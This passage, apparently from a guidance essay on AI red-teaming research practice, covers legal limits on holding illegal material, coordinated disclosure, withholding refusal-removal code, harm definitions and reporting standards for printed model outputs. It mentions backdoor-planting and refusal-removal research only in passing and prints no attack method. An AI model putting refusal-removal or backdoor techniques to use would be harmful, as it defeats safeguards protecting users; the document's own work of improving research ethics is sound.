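All five options work only if researchers may lawfully hold the full text. Kirk and colleagues say that child abuse and terrorism material probably needs safeguards beyond theirs. Redaction doesn't help with sexual material about children that is illegal even for a test, because making or keeping it may itself be the crime. Sending it to another researcher on request could be a further crime.

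Good intentions give researchers less legal protection than many may assume. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, point out that the US exemption for good-faith security research is part of the Justice Department's guidelines for prosecutors, updated in 2022, and is not written into law. Some of this research may therefore be unlawful even though nobody will prosecute it. The exemption concerns computer security, so relying on it for sexual material about children would be reckless. Laws also differ between countries, and sometimes between states or provinces, so a team with members in two places may need legal advice in both.

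A developer's permission protects researchers from breaking its terms of use, but no company can waive the criminal law. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* tested only models whose licences allowed it or for which the researchers had authorisation. They asked several other companies for permission to test their closed models, got no reply, and left those models out.

Researchers without explicit legal authority should therefore not generate this material at all, but they may still be able to show that a danger exists. Lent and colleagues describe how researchers found child abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset for training image models, by examining the data rather than prompting a model. The discovery meant that any model trained on the dataset might produce illegal images, and the dataset's makers took it offline.

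### What researchers do in practice

Lent and colleagues also examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published between 2019 and 2024. They found that:

- 41 of the papers did not discuss ethics at all
- none reported coordinated disclosure
- 36% shared no working code

The survey covers papers on language-model security broadly, including attacks that plant hidden behaviour in a model or recover private data from it. Few of these papers would have had harmful answers to print, so the survey is only indirect evidence of how researchers present them. It still suggests that peer review alone doesn't make authors explain their precautions.

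The disclosure figure is probably not as bad as it looks. Some authors may have warned a company without saying so in the paper. Others attacked models they had trained themselves, or old ones such as Google's BERT, where a warning might have seemed pointless. Lent and colleagues give a better example, a 2024 paper whose authors told OpenAI about a flaw and published only after the company had dealt with it.

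They advise researchers to contact the developer 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did. For open-weight models, they recommend at least trying to reach the makers, for instance by email or by posting on the site that hosts the model. Email is better when the flaw is serious, because a public post also alerts attackers.

Leaving out code can also be justified. Lent and colleagues want researchers to share it because attackers will find time to rebuild an attack, while busy defenders may not. But in research on unrestricted models, the code may be the method for removing a model's refusals. Lent and colleagues accept that authors may withhold code if they explain why, and add that such authors should ask themselves whether to publish at all. Qi and colleagues compromised by promising to release their code without the data.

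Papers that do measure harmful outputs are often weak in how they define and judge harm. Of 76 such papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model. Only 13 of the 76 used human annotators.

Company reports give too few examples, whereas the papers of 2023 printed striking answers with little information about how they were chosen. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed of their time, yet none included an example question from any of its chemical or biological tests. One of Anthropic's tests had 33 private questions about biological weapons,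 and readers could not tell whether the model had to recall isolated facts or plan a project, though a single redacted question would probably have made this clear.

Besides safety, companies have another reason to keep test questions private. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the ability being tested. Reed and colleagues reply that a single example reveals very little of a test.

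### Checklists and reporting standards

Several sets of guidance now cover parts of the problem:

| Guidance | What it covers | What it recommends that bears on printed examples |
|---|---|---|
| HarmCheck | Research on harmful text | Warn, mark, correct and show respect |
| NeurIPS paper checklist, item on safeguards | Release of risky data and models | Describe the safeguards |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Chemical and biological question tests in developers' reports | Give at least one question and answer, and say whether they are typical |
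| International network's best practice | Automated tests of ability | Check automatic grades against human judgement |
| ISED Canada | Evaluations in general | Withhold dangerous details, but describe the data |

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, fill in a checklist. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reproduces the item on safeguards, which concerns data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors who release neither can answer "not applicable", as *Beyond Disclosure*, a legal paper, did. Authors who printed complete weapon instructions in an appendix could seemingly give the same answer, as long as they released no dataset or model, though other parts of the review process might catch the problem.

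*STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closer to what readers of harmful outputs need. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and, if a model did the grading, whether anyone compared its grades with people's. A developer can mask large parts of its example and still get full credit if the rest shows how complex the task is and the developer states whether the example is typical. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* is meant for fixed sets of questions and is not designed to be sufficient for red-teaming, which produces many striking outputs.

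The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), has a similar limit in that it explicitly leaves out red-teaming. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Withholding requests and answers makes evaluations hard for outsiders to reproduce, which is another reason to let an independent body see them.

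None of these documents alone explains how to print a dangerous answer, so authors currently have to combine them. HarmCheck covers how the text looks on the page but not whether it could help an attacker, and the standards for dangerous-capability tests mainly concern scores.

### What to state beside each example

A paper can fit most of what a reader needs into a few lines next to the example, with a pointer to the full methods:

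- the request, or a description of it if the wording is itself dangerous
- the exact model and version, what had been done to its safety training, the sampling settings, and whether it could search the web
- how many answers the authors generated and how they chose this one
- what they cut or masked, roughly how much, and why
- the score, who or what gave it, and what counted as harmful
- whether anyone checked that the content is true or would work, and what qualified them to judge, with a correction beside any false claim
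- what the original model, or an ordinary web search, gave for the same request
- who outside the team has seen the full text, and how a researcher can ask to see it
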